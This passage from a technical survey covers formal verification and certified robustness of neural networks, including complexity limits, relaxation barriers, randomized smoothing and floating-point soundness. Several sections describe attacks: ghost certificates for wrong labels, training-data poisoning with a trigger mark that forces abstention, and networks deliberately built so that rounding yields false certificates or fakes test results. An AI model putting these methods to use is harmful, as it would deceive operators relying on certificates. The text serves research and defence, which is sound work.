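Bound propagation avoids repeated calls, but nearly all large language models are transformers, whose attention layers quickly loosen the bounds as the network gets deeper. The library behind alpha-beta-CROWN supports transformers, according to Ladner and colleagues, but its bounds may still be too loose to prove anything about a large model. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced fixed bounds with adjustable ones and verified many cases that earlier methods could not. Its advantage over those methods grew with the depth of the network.

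The largest language model in these direct trials is GPT-2, with 124 million parameters and 12 layers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether changes to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, can alter GPT-2's choice of next token. It uses zonotopes, the sets of linked linear expressions that Zorro uses for uncertain training data. For changes within a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 texts. Replacing a word would normally move its embedding much further than that.

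The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor. A factor of 1.5 certified 54% of the texts but produced some false certificates in testing. A factor of 2 produced none in 150 checks on GPT-2, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that the method is sound. Each certificate also covers only one token. If each token had an independent 40% chance of passing, ten in a row would pass about once in 10,000 attempts.

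Certifiers can handle actual word changes in much smaller models. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tests two-layer classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. The classifiers are recurrent models rather than transformers, so they read one token at a time and carry a summary forward. After ordinary training, none of their predictions could be certified against synonym substitution. With certified training, the best-balanced design reached 83.7% accuracy, and 72.2% of reviews stayed certified no matter how many copies of a fixed passage came before them.

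Interval bounds of this kind took 0.1 to 0.65 seconds per review on one processor thread, regardless of the number of copies. CROWN's tighter bounds took 160 to 181 seconds on other recurrent designs, using four threads. The certificates do not cover inserted or deleted words, and they assume exact arithmetic. The models with the 72.2% result retained no detectable information about a review after another 4,096 neutral words, so they would be little use for long conversations.

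Researchers are now aiming to verify larger models, as in Duong, Le and Nguyen's *ZonoGPT: Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models* (September 2026). An abstract domain is the type of set, such as a box or a zonotope, that a verifier passes through the network.

The GPT-2 model in the trial is still far smaller than later language models. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,400 times as many, and Kimi K2, an open model released in 2025, has about a trillion, or 8,000 times as many. Voting methods have no comparable size limit. Xiang and colleagues also ran RobustRAG on GPT-3.5, whose weights OpenAI has not released.

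## What has been proved about the limits

Faster processors and better software could reduce many of the problems described so far, but others would remain. Mathematicians have proved that some kinds of certifier must be slow on certain networks or must fail to certify certain robust predictions. Each proof applies to one kind of certifier under stated assumptions, and switching to another method can avoid most of the limits on fast certifiers.

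### Exact verification in the worst case

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check. Searching for a counterexample is in NP because one forward pass shows whether a given input breaks the property. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

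The proof turns another NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not c" becomes 1 − c. Each clause then becomes a small piece of network that computes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

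where the q's are the clause's three terms. The result is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The last layer adds up the results, so with n clauses the output reaches n only if every clause is true. A verifier that could quickly decide whether any input produces n would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

Real network inputs can also take values between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues add neurons meant to keep each input x close to 0 or 1, by requiring that ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) lie between 0 and ε. As printed, this condition excludes nothing, because it holds for every x from 0 to 1. The mistake is easily repaired, for example by requiring ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) = ½, which only 0 and 1 satisfy. Sälzer and Lange later published a corrected proof, and the theorem is not in doubt.

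*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. With two or more, even approximating it within a constant factor is NP-hard. Designers of Lipschitz networks avoid this problem by building every layer with a known Lipschitz constant.

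### What this leaves open for trained networks

If P ≠ NP, as most theorists believe, no exact verifier is fast on every network. This does not determine how long verification takes on the networks people train. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of networks with 300 ReLUs. Such networks could in principle require 2^300 cases, but their verifier succeeded because it could leave many of the neurons out of its search. In Kaulen's benchmark of networks trained for certification, 95% of the problems finished within 1,000 seconds.

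*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that adding a little random noise to a network's parameters does not remove the hard cases of verification, so the difficulty does not depend on weights lining up exactly. Such noise does remove the worst cases of the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear optimisation, which explains why that method is fast in practice.

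The proof uses 3-SAT formulas that either have a solution or violate at least a tenth of their clauses however their variables are set. Telling these two kinds apart is still NP-hard. Soltanalian builds a network with one hidden layer whose highest output is a third of the number of clauses that can be true at once. For 600 clauses, the maximum is 200 if the formula has a solution and at most 180 if it doesn't. Random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 on every weight almost never moves the maximum across the midpoint of 190. A verifier that was fast on average after such noise would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for NP-complete problems, which most theorists consider impossible.

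Soltanalian's theorem still lets an adversary choose the network before the noise is added, and he does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Training is also very different from adding noise, and certified training is designed to find networks that are easy to verify.

### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

Theorists have often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis to show how slow exact verification has to be, because NP-completeness alone doesn't determine this. The hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999, is that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables, where c is a positive constant.

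Froese and colleagues used the hypothesis to argue that a very simple exact method is close to the best possible. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is linear within each one. The method checks these regions one by one. With d inputs and one hidden layer of n neurons, the maximum number of regions grows roughly in proportion to n^d. Five inputs and 300 neurons can produce up to about 20 billion regions. Under the hypothesis, the exponent in the running time has to grow in proportion to d, whatever the method.

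AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, the number of variables. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 with no human input. An OpenAI model independently found a similar result, and both companies produced versions of their proofs for the proof checker Lean.

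The lower bounds that Froese and colleagues derived from the hypothesis have therefore lost their support, though they may still be true. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow makes this point about all such results in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. The NP-hardness results stand because they never depended on the hypothesis. P versus NP was still open in early December, when Fortnow advised readers in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the same blog, not to expect AI to settle it soon.

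Froese and colleagues also prove a hardness result that rules out running times such as 2^d times a fixed power of the network's size. The result relies on a separate assumption about parameterized problems, FPT ≠ W[1]. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies this assumption, but the assumption could still hold if the hypothesis were refuted.

Nobody appears to have drawn a practical consequence for verifiers, and there are good reasons not to expect one soon. The exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows like n log log n ÷ √(log n). With logarithms to base 2 and no hidden constant, the exponent for a formula with a million variables would be about 970,000 instead of 1,000,000. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method used in today's practical 3-SAT solvers.

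The algorithm also doesn't improve on existing ones for some other NP-complete problems, such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Translating verification into 3-SAT would probably create too many as well. If a neuron adds up 1,000 products of 16-bit numbers, encoding that sum takes many thousands of true-or-false variables.

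### A ceiling on layer-by-layer bounds

Fast certifiers avoid the exponential search by accepting looser bounds. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that a large family of these certifiers, including those that use interval bounds or CROWN's linear bounds, shares a limit on how tight the bounds can be.

All these methods replace the bent line of a ReLU with a larger, convex region, meaning one without dents or holes. The smallest such region is the triangle between the bent line and the straight line joining its end points. Using this triangle for every neuron gives the best bound that any method in the family can reach. Some researchers had tried solving the dual instead, an equivalent optimisation problem with one penalty for each violated constraint. Salman and colleagues proved that, for common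 networks, the best bound from this approach is the same.

The ceiling can be seen in the earlier example of a complete verifier, where the lead of "car" over "airplane" was

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.1, for x between −1 and 1.

The lead's true minimum is 0.1, but the best straight lines proved only that it is at least −0.15. The triangles also give −0.15, so no choice of lines could have certified this prediction. At x = 0 the second neuron outputs zero, but its triangle allows any value up to 0.25, which gives a lead as low as 0 − 0.25 + 0.1 = −0.15.

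The theorem means that a limit exists, but experiments are needed to find how low it is for real networks. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 years of processor time to compute it for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The best possible relaxation certified only slightly larger input changes than an existing fast method. The smallest successful attacks they found were 1.5 to 5 times as large as the changes that the fast method could certify. Some of that gap may come from imperfect attacks, but comparisons with an exact verifier showed that much of it remained even with the best possible relaxation.

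This limit applies to one family of methods, and several others avoid it. In the example, splitting the problem at x = 0 was enough to finish the proof. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes another method, which still treats one neuron at a time but bounds its output using all its separate inputs instead of only their weighted sum. The resulting fast algorithm did better than the strongest possible algorithm subject to the limit. But finding the tightest relaxation of a whole network is as hard as exact verification.

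### Datasets on which interval bounds fail

Interval bounds are looser still, but certified training can adapt a network to them. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, asked whether there is always a network that interval bounds can certify. They placed points on a line, two units apart, with alternating labels. A classifier can be robust at every point for any radius below 1, but interval bounds cannot certify any network with one hidden layer at radius α on a set of 2/α + 5 or more such points. For a radius of 0.5, nine points are enough to make certifying such a network impossible.

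The proof works because real slopes can cancel, whereas interval widths only add up. Take six points at 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, and a network that zigzags between −1 and 1:

−1 + ReLU(x − 2) − 2 ReLU(x − 4) + 2 ReLU(x − 6) − 2 ReLU(x − 8) + 2 ReLU(x − 10).

Near the last point, all five neurons are active. Their slopes are 1, −2, 2, −2 and 2, which add up to 1, so the output changes slowly and the label is safe for any radius below 1. Interval arithmetic adds the absolute values of the slopes and gets 9, so it can certify only a radius below 1/9. Making some neurons active to the left of their breakpoints and others to the right spreads the overestimate more evenly, but each additional change in the output's direction still adds to it, and eventually it exceeds the limit.

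For deeper networks, Mirman and colleagues prove that three points are enough to make interval bounds fail, whatever the network's shape. The requirement is much stricter, though, because the same network must be certifiable for every range that stops short of halfway between neighbouring points. An earlier theorem they cite shows that networks suited to intervals can approximate any continuous function, so certifying a smaller, fixed radius may still be possible.

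Mirman and colleagues suggest that these limits explain why certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is so far below ordinary accuracy. The connection seems weak, because images with different labels in standard datasets are much further apart than twice the usual radius, so certificates don't need to reach halfway between them. The networks in use also have more than one hidden layer. The theorems prove that interval bounds limit what can be certified, but they don't show how much of the measured gap this explains.

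### Smoothing larger pictures

Randomized smoothing has a different limit, which concerns small changes to every pixel at once. A smoothing certificate covers an ℓ2 distance of σ Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p the winning label's share of the vote. If a picture consists of d values and each moves by ε, the ℓ2 distance is ε√d. The certificate therefore covers

ε = σ Φ⁻¹(p) ÷ √d.

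The table compares a small colour picture with a large one, for a label that wins 99% of the vote.

| | 32 × 32 pixels | 224 × 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Values (d) | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| √d | 55 | 388 |
| Change certified for every value, with σ = 127.5 levels | 5.4 levels | 0.8 levels |
| σ needed to certify 8 levels | 191 levels | 1,334 levels |

The large picture would need noise more than five times as strong as the full brightness range of 255 levels. Taking more noisy copies doesn't help much, because the formula already assumes that p is known exactly. Even with a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies, the ℓ2 radius would be at most 3.81σ. With σ = 127.5, that would certify only 8.8 levels for the small picture and 1.3 for the large one.

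In 2020, three groups studied whether another kind of noise would do better. Kumar, Levine and colleagues proved that the radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d for a wide class of distributions with independent noise on each value. Blum and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues, reached similar conclusions for more general noise.

When independent noise of strength σ is added to each of an input's d values, it mostly cancels out in their average, leaving a standard deviation of σ/√d. Suppose a classifier answers "car" whenever that average is below some threshold. An attacker who brightens every value by ε raises the average by the full ε, which reverses the vote once ε is several times σ/√d. The certifier uses only the votes, so it has to allow for the possibility that the network is this classifier. With a 99% vote, a standard inequality then limits the certified change in each value to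 about 11σ/√d for any independent noise of strength σ. Gaussian noise achieves 2.33σ/√d, so a better distribution could improve the constant but not the dependence on d.

But a larger picture may also tolerate more noise. The large picture in the table has 7 × 7 = 49 pixels for every pixel of the small one. Averaging each block of 49 divides the noise by 7, which reduces 1,334 levels to 191, the amount required for the small picture. An attack of 8 levels on every value is still 8 levels after averaging, so the extra pixels do no harm if the object is recognisable in the shrunken picture. The limit matters most when the label depends on fine detail, such as a hairline crack in a machine part, because averaging removes the detail along with the noise.

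The proofs cover certifiers that use only the share of votes each class receives. They don't apply to methods that use the network's weights, such as interval bounds, or to smoothing certificates for ℓ2 distance, whose radii do not shrink as d grows.

### The function that training would have to find

These results all allow for a classifier that is accurate and robust and takes little computation to certify. In *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, Leino (2023) proved that such a function exists whenever inputs with different labels lie at least 2ε apart.

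With two labels, the construction makes the winning label's lead equal to the distance from x to the decision boundary, where the label changes. Moving x by some length changes this distance by at most the same length, so the lead has a Lipschitz constant of 1 everywhere. If the lead is 0.3, no change shorter than 0.3 can alter the label, but a change of 0.3 in the right direction reaches the boundary. The Lipschitz check, which needs only the lead and the constant, is therefore exact for every input. If the boundary is at least ε away from all natural inputs, certified accuracy is 100%.

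Mangal and colleagues use this theorem to argue that accuracy, robustness and efficient certification need not conflict. A well-known argument that they do conflict relies on an artificial dataset whose classes overlap, so nearly identical inputs can have different correct labels. In standard image datasets, however, the classes are well separated at the usual radii.

Such a function is easy to write down for the training pictures alone. Each label's score can be minus the distance to the nearest training picture with that label. A change of length r alters each score by at most r, so it narrows the gap between two scores by at most 2r. On a training picture, the correct label scores 0 and every other label scores −2ε or lower, so a radius of ε is certain. This classifier certifies the whole training set without any training. But it works badly on new photographs because it classifies them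 by their pixel distance to old ones, and two photographs of the same car can differ in almost every pixel. Training would have to find the correct boundary from a limited number of examples to get new pictures right as well, and the theorem gives no method for doing that.

The theorem also puts no limit on the size of the network. Leino shows that ReLU networks are poorly suited to the task because they are made of flat pieces, while the set of points at a fixed distance from a corner is curved. Suppose the label is "airplane" when both inputs are negative and "car" otherwise. A simple network can use the larger input as the lead of "car" over "airplane". The point (0.9, 0.9) is 1.27 away from the airplane region, whose nearest point is the corner (0, 0), but the Lipschitz check certifies only 0.9. If the required radius is 1, the point fails the check even though it is safe.

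The problem gets worse with more inputs. Next to such a corner, the check cannot certify any car point at radius 1 if all its inputs lie between 0 and 1. With two inputs, 21% of these points are in fact robust at that radius, and with ten inputs, 99.8% are. With 3,072 inputs, as in a CIFAR-10 picture, the point where every input is 0.9 is about 50 away from the nearest airplane, but the check still certifies it only to radius 0.9.

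A larger network can approximate the curve with more flat pieces, so certification requires more capacity than robust classification alone. Leino warns that the extra capacity could make robustness carry over less well to new pictures, and suggests replacing ReLUs with smooth activation functions. No one knows how much capacity photographs would require. Doubling the size of LipNeXt barely raised its certified accuracy on ImageNet, and the existence theorem can't show whether the remaining errors come from the network's size, its design, or the training data.

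## Tests of certificates under attack and on real hardware

A certificate applies to an exact mathematical function and to changes to the input within a stated distance. In live use, an attacker may make larger changes, and the processor rounds most of the numbers it computes. Researchers have tested how much of the guarantee still holds under these conditions, and the verification competition has counted how often the tools return wrong verdicts.

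### Valid certificates for wrong answers

Mangal and colleagues prove that if a system answers only when it has a certificate, no input it answers is a successful attack. Cullen and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that a certificate doesn't show whether anyone attacked the input. The two claims concern different attackers, so they don't contradict each other.

Suppose the input is a single number. The network answers "car" below zero and "truck" otherwise, and the certifier approves an answer if no change of up to 1 in the input could alter it. It therefore certifies inputs more than 1 away from zero. Suppose the picture of a particular car corresponds to −0.5.

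An attacker who can move the input by at most 1 can reach 0.5, which the network classifies as "truck". The system abstains there because 0.5 is too close to zero to certify. An attacker who moves the input by 1.7 reaches 1.2, where the system outputs "truck" with a certificate. The certificate is valid because the network classifies every input from 0.2 to 2.2 as "truck". The original picture is outside that range.

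The proof by Mangal and colleagues assumes that the attacker stays within the certified radius. The certificate then covers the original input, which must have the same label as the altered version. But an attacker could still alter an input without losing the certificate. If an attacker moved another car from −1.8 to −1.3, the system would still certify "car". Lorenz and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a certificate can guarantee that an attacker did not manipulate the input.

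*Position* accepts that the guarantee holds for attackers who stay within the radius, but warns that relying on it for security can be security theatre. The warning seems fair where nothing else keeps attackers within the radius. Someone who uploads a file, for example, can change it as much as they like, as long as nobody notices.

An attacker may need to change a picture only slightly. If the original and the altered picture both have certificates of radius ε but different labels, their certified ranges cannot overlap, so the pictures must be more than 2ε apart. For a radius of 36 brightness levels, that is an ℓ2 distance of 72 levels. Changing about 5,200 of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224-pixel picture by one level each covers this distance. A real attack usually has to change the picture more, but the change can be much larger than this before a person would notice.

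*Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2025) tested such attacks on ImageNet classifiers protected by randomized smoothing. For each classifier and noise level, the study used 100 pictures that the classifier labelled correctly and certified. The attacker knew everything about the network and changed mainly the parts of each picture that most influenced the network's decision.

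In one example, the original picture had a certified radius of 0.40. After a change of length 4, the classifier gave a wrong label with a certified radius of 1.23. Spread evenly across the picture, a change of that length would shift each value by less than three brightness levels. A radius of 1.23 is the largest possible with 1,000 noisy copies and a σ of 0.5, so the classifier apparently gave every copy the wrong label. An operator therefore couldn't catch such attacks by accepting only answers with a large radius.

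Against a group of three networks with σ = 0.25, the attacker obtained a certificate for a label chosen in advance on more than 80% of the pictures. The success rate was lower with more noise. The rate was close to 100% when any wrong label would do, but according to the paper's appendix, this figure counts every picture that lost its original certified label as a success, which could include abstentions. The 80% figure is better evidence because it counts only certificates for the chosen label. Vo and colleagues stress that all these certificates are valid, and advise against treating a certificate as a sign that the label is correct.

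### Forcing the system to abstain

An attacker who can't make the system give a wrong answer may still be able to make it abstain. In the one-number example, a car at −1.5 gets a certificate. If an attacker moves it to −0.8, the network still classifies it as a car, but the certifier can't certify that result, so the system abstains.

*Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that every defence based on checking local robustness has this weakness, even with a complete certifier. Such defences reject some non-adversarial inputs that the network classifies correctly. The paper also demonstrates the attack on leading certified networks.

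An attacker who can move inputs by ε could force a system that requires certificates for ε to abstain, unless the original input has a certificate for 2ε. A system that requires certificates for 36 levels, facing an attacker limited to the same distance, is therefore sure to answer correctly only on the share of pictures given by its certified accuracy at 72 levels. For LipNeXt trained on CIFAR-10 without generated pictures, that share must lie between its certified accuracy of 73% at 36 levels and 43% to 46% at 108 levels.

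Smoothing has the same problem. When Vo and colleagues tried to make a single network with σ = 0.5 give a chosen wrong label, a change of length 2 made the system abstain on 84% of the pictures. With σ = 0.25 or σ = 1.0, it abstained on only 8%. The change was probably large enough at σ = 0.25 to win the vote for the wrong label and too small at σ = 1.0 to affect the vote much, while at σ = 0.5 it left most votes too close for the system to choose a label.

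Lorenz and colleagues studied an attacker who adds pictures with a small mark and random labels to the training set, so that the network never learns a stable answer for marked pictures. Anyone who later adds the mark to an input can make the certifier fail. In tests on handwritten digits, the added pictures made up 1% of the training set. The table shows the share of marked test pictures that received a certificate.

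| Range (brightness from 0 to 1) | Ordinary training, clean data | Ordinary training, poisoned data | Certified training, clean data | Certified training, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96.9% | 53.6% | 98.2% | 49.2% |
| 0.02 | 88.3% | 15.6% | 97.2% | 33.8% |
| 0.03 | 58.3% | 1.4% | 96.5% | 45.9% |
| 0.04 | 20.6% | 0.0% | 95.7% | 84.7% |
| 0.05 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 94.8% | 93.6% |

The figures that suggest certified training defeats the attack at the larger ranges include certificates for wrong labels. Averaged over the five ranges, the poisoned networks with certified training labelled only 8.8% of marked pictures correctly. Even if the other four networks got every marked picture wrong, the network for a range of 0.05 could be right on at most 44%. It certified 93.6%, so about half of the marked pictures or more must have received a certified wrong answer, which is worse for an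 operator than an abstention.

A supplier who controls the whole training process can do more damage. For ranges of 0.02 and above, this version of the attack left 10% to 21% of marked pictures with a certificate. Across all their experiments, which also covered traffic signs, Lorenz and colleagues report reductions of up to 95 percentage points.

A release test would probably miss the poisoning, because with certified training the poisoned networks scored within 0.1 points of the clean ones on unmarked digits. Lorenz and colleagues also adapted existing defences against hidden triggers, but these had little or no effect.

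### What a forced fallback costs

Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person needs at least a few seconds to classify an input, roughly a thousand times as long as a network. Suppose a service receives 10,000 pictures an hour, abstains on 2.8% of them, and has a person spend five seconds on each rejected picture. That is 23 minutes of work per hour. Now suppose an attacker adds 1,000 marked pictures an hour and the system abstains on 66% of those, as in the table at a range of 0.02. Traffic rises by 10%, but the work more than triples to 78 minutes per hour, which is more than one reviewer can do.

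A simpler model or a set of rules avoids the queue but gives worse answers. Lorenz and colleagues write the average quality as

(1 − a) × quality of the model + a × quality of the fallback,

where a is the abstention rate. If the model is right 98% of the time and the rules 80%, an attacker who raises a from 3% to 66% lowers the average from about 97% to 86%.

A cascading ensemble passes an input to another certified network when the first can't certify it. Mangal's *Research Statement* reports that certificates from these ensembles are unsound. For example, suppose the first network certifies "car" at input −1.2 with a radius of 1. At −0.7 its check fails, so the system turns to a second network, which certifies "truck". Each certificate is valid for its own network, but the system's answer has changed over a distance of 0.5, within the first certificate's radius. Running several certifiers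 on the same network doesn't cause this problem, because all their proofs apply to the same function.

### Why rounding can invalidate a proof

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits. In the common 64-bit format, adding 1 to 2^53 has no effect, because the result needs one digit too many. The computer therefore gets 0 for 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 if it works from left to right, but 1 if it subtracts first. In the 32-bit format, the same problem starts at 2^24, or about 17 million.

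A neural network adds up long lists of products, and parallel processors may add them in a different order from one run to the next. The same network can therefore give slightly different scores for the same picture, depending on the hardware, the software and sometimes chance.

*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) searched for inputs within the certified radius that were labeled differently because of rounding. The search succeeded for more than half of randomly generated linear classifiers and 15% of the time on a network for handwritten digits. In theory, both rates should have been zero. For a linear classifier, the certified radius is the exact distance to the decision boundary, so a rounding error in the last digit can be enough to invalidate the certificate. These rates include any counterexample whose distance was within the radius as computed by ordinary software, even though that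 software also rounds. The paper also ran a stricter test that required the exact distance to be within the radius.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, object more generally that many verifiers account for rounding only to ensure that their bounds contain the exact-arithmetic result. The deployed network's output may fall outside those bounds. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because it still analyses a different network from the deployed one.

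Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depended on the order or precision of the calculations. They tested several well-known verifiers on these networks, including some based on interval bounds and others on more precise symbolic bounds, and every one failed to bound the deployed network correctly. A dishonest supplier who knew enough about the customer's computers could build such a network, but the experiment didn't measure how often an honestly trained network would cause the same failure.

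### How much rounding matters for ordinary networks

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested the formally verified certifier by Tobler and colleagues, which makes no rounding errors itself but assumes that the network makes none either. The three networks in the test classified digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 pictures, with standard radii between 0.141 and 0.3.

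Murray found false certificates for all three networks, but only at tiny radii. The table gives the radii for different number formats.

| Number format of the network | Radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.0004 to 0.009 |
| 32-bit | 0.00000004 to 0.000002 |
| 64-bit | 10^−16 to 5 × 10^−15 |

Attacks on every certified test picture at the standard radii found no false certificates for the 32-bit networks. Rounding looks harmless for networks like these, but the margin is much smaller in the 16-bit format, which many operators use to save memory and time.

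When Murray manipulated the networks to enlarge their rounding errors, accuracy fell by less than two points and the certifier still certified most of the test pictures. But at the standard radii, the attack now found false certificates for 24 digits (0.25% of those certified), 204 pictures of clothing (2.5%) and 370 CIFAR-10 pictures (7.9%), and it may have missed others. Someone who buys a network therefore has more reason to worry about rounding than a team that trains its own.

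Randomized smoothing is vulnerable for another reason. Its proof relies on overlap between the noisy copies of two similar pictures, but when a computer adds noise to a pixel value, the last digits of the result can reveal the original value. A network could therefore, in principle, tell which picture a noisy copy came from. Voráček and Hein (2023), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, give a simple classifier with a certified radius of 1.26, even though a counterexample lies about 0.8 away.

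Voráček and Hein also describe a classifier that sorts CIFAR-10 pictures into two groups. Smoothing certifies it at radius 3 on all of the first 1,000 test pictures, but each picture has a counterexample within a distance of 1. A company could use this flaw to fake good results on a test set that it knows in advance. They compare this to the diesel scandal, in which cars detected the laboratory test and reduced their emissions during it.

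### Repairs and what they cost

Voráček and Hein offer a sound version of smoothing for pictures stored with a limited number of brightness levels. It takes essentially the same time as the usual version and gave very similar certificates on the ordinary classifiers they tested, so there seems to be little reason not to use it for pictures.

The repair for Lipschitz certificates is more complicated. Rounding can move a network's scores by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so no Lipschitz constant can cover it. Murray instead adds an allowance to the check. In simplified form, the certifier approves an answer if

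gap between the top two scores > K × ε + allowance for rounding,

where K limits how fast the gap can change in exact arithmetic. The allowance has to cover the largest possible rounding error at every input within ε, and the certifier must also rule out numbers too large for the format.

The check takes milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor, and Murray ran it on a test set of 500,000 records. It rejected every false certificate he had found. Certified accuracy fell only slightly, except on CIFAR-10. There, measuring the network's rounding errors in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment recovered most of the loss. The method so far covers networks of fully connected layers with ReLUs. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the Python program he used in the tests is unverified.

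Bound propagation can account for rounding by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, as *Getting a-Round Guarantees* recommends. Over many layers, this can widen the bounds considerably. In Murray's comparison, GPUPoly, a verifier that takes this kind of precaution, certified almost nothing on four of five networks in the 32-bit format. It was also more than ten times slower than his certifier.

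None of this fully resolves the problem Szász and colleagues raise. They prove that interval arithmetic covers the deployed result if it follows the order of additions that gives the lowest or highest value, but finding that order can take far more computation. They also mention the alternative of running the network in fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors have a known limit. That changes the deployed network instead of the certifier, so a team would have to measure the network's accuracy again.

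### Wrong verdicts in the 2026 competition

Even without rounding, a programming error can make a verifier wrong. Ladner and colleagues report that eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 verification competition returned incorrect results in the main track. The last column shows incorrect results as a share of all correct and incorrect results.

| Tool | Correct verdicts | Incorrect results | Share incorrect |
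|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | 3.4% |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | 4.0% |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | 0.9% |
| Act | 1,558 | 10 | 0.6% |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | 0.4% |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | 0.06% |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | 0.03% |

The count includes counterexamples that a tool announced but did not supply, so not all of these are false certificates. Missing counterexamples may explain most of Agate's total, since the organisers credited it with 254 proofs and no counterexamples. Its developer describes it as an early, unfinished version. Act compares its calculated bounds with sample runs of the network to catch errors, but it still returned ten incorrect results.

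The other five tools, including Vibecheck, have no recorded errors, but the counts may leave out some false proofs. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they discover a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. One benchmark avoids this problem by turning 100 logic formulas with known answers into networks.

Alpha-beta-CROWN's rate of 0.03% is below the 0.1% chance of error that smoothing usually allows. But a software error may recur every time the verifier checks the same kind of network, whereas smoothing's sampling errors are random. A release team could reduce the risk by running a second, independently written verifier on the same pictures and investigating any disagreement.

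Rounding also makes it hard to decide who is right. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance. One tool could then prove a property while another submitted an accepted counterexample to it, and both would count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, the input must be within the stated range exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software and check the output:

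- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample counts as correct, and any tool that claimed a proof loses points.
- If the output violates the property only when they allow an error of up to 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the result doesn't count against other tools' proofs.

Suppose the claim is that "car" always has the highest score, and a tool submits a counterexample in which "car" still leads by 0.00005. That tool earns points, and so does a tool that proved the claim. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because the reference software also rounds numbers and a borderline case could give a different result on another system.

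Their longer-term goal is to require tools to submit proofs that a separate program can check. For a branch-and-bound search, the proof could list how the verifier split the problem and why the lead stays positive in each case. A checker wouldn't have to repeat the search for good splits, so it could be much simpler than the verifier and easier to verify. The checker would still need to specify whether its proof covers the network in exact arithmetic or as the computer runs it.

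## Case reports from aviation and security, and what regulators ask

Few public accounts describe certification on a system in service. The most detailed cases come from aviation, where engineers have verified small networks before release. There is much less evidence from computer security, even though its systems face attackers every day. European rules do not require formal proof.

### Collision avoidance with five inputs

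ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises when to turn and how sharply. Its logic fills a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for approved aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 networks to imitate the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers, according to Ladner and colleagues. Five inputs describe the state of the two aircraft, and five outputs score the possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

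Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks in 2017. One requires that the network never choose "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The property covers a whole range of distances, angles and speeds, not just small changes to one recorded encounter. A proof applies to every live input in that range, so no certifier has to run during the flight.

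This is feasible because there are only five inputs. Dividing the range of each into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes to check. Doing the same for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture would give 10^3,072 boxes.

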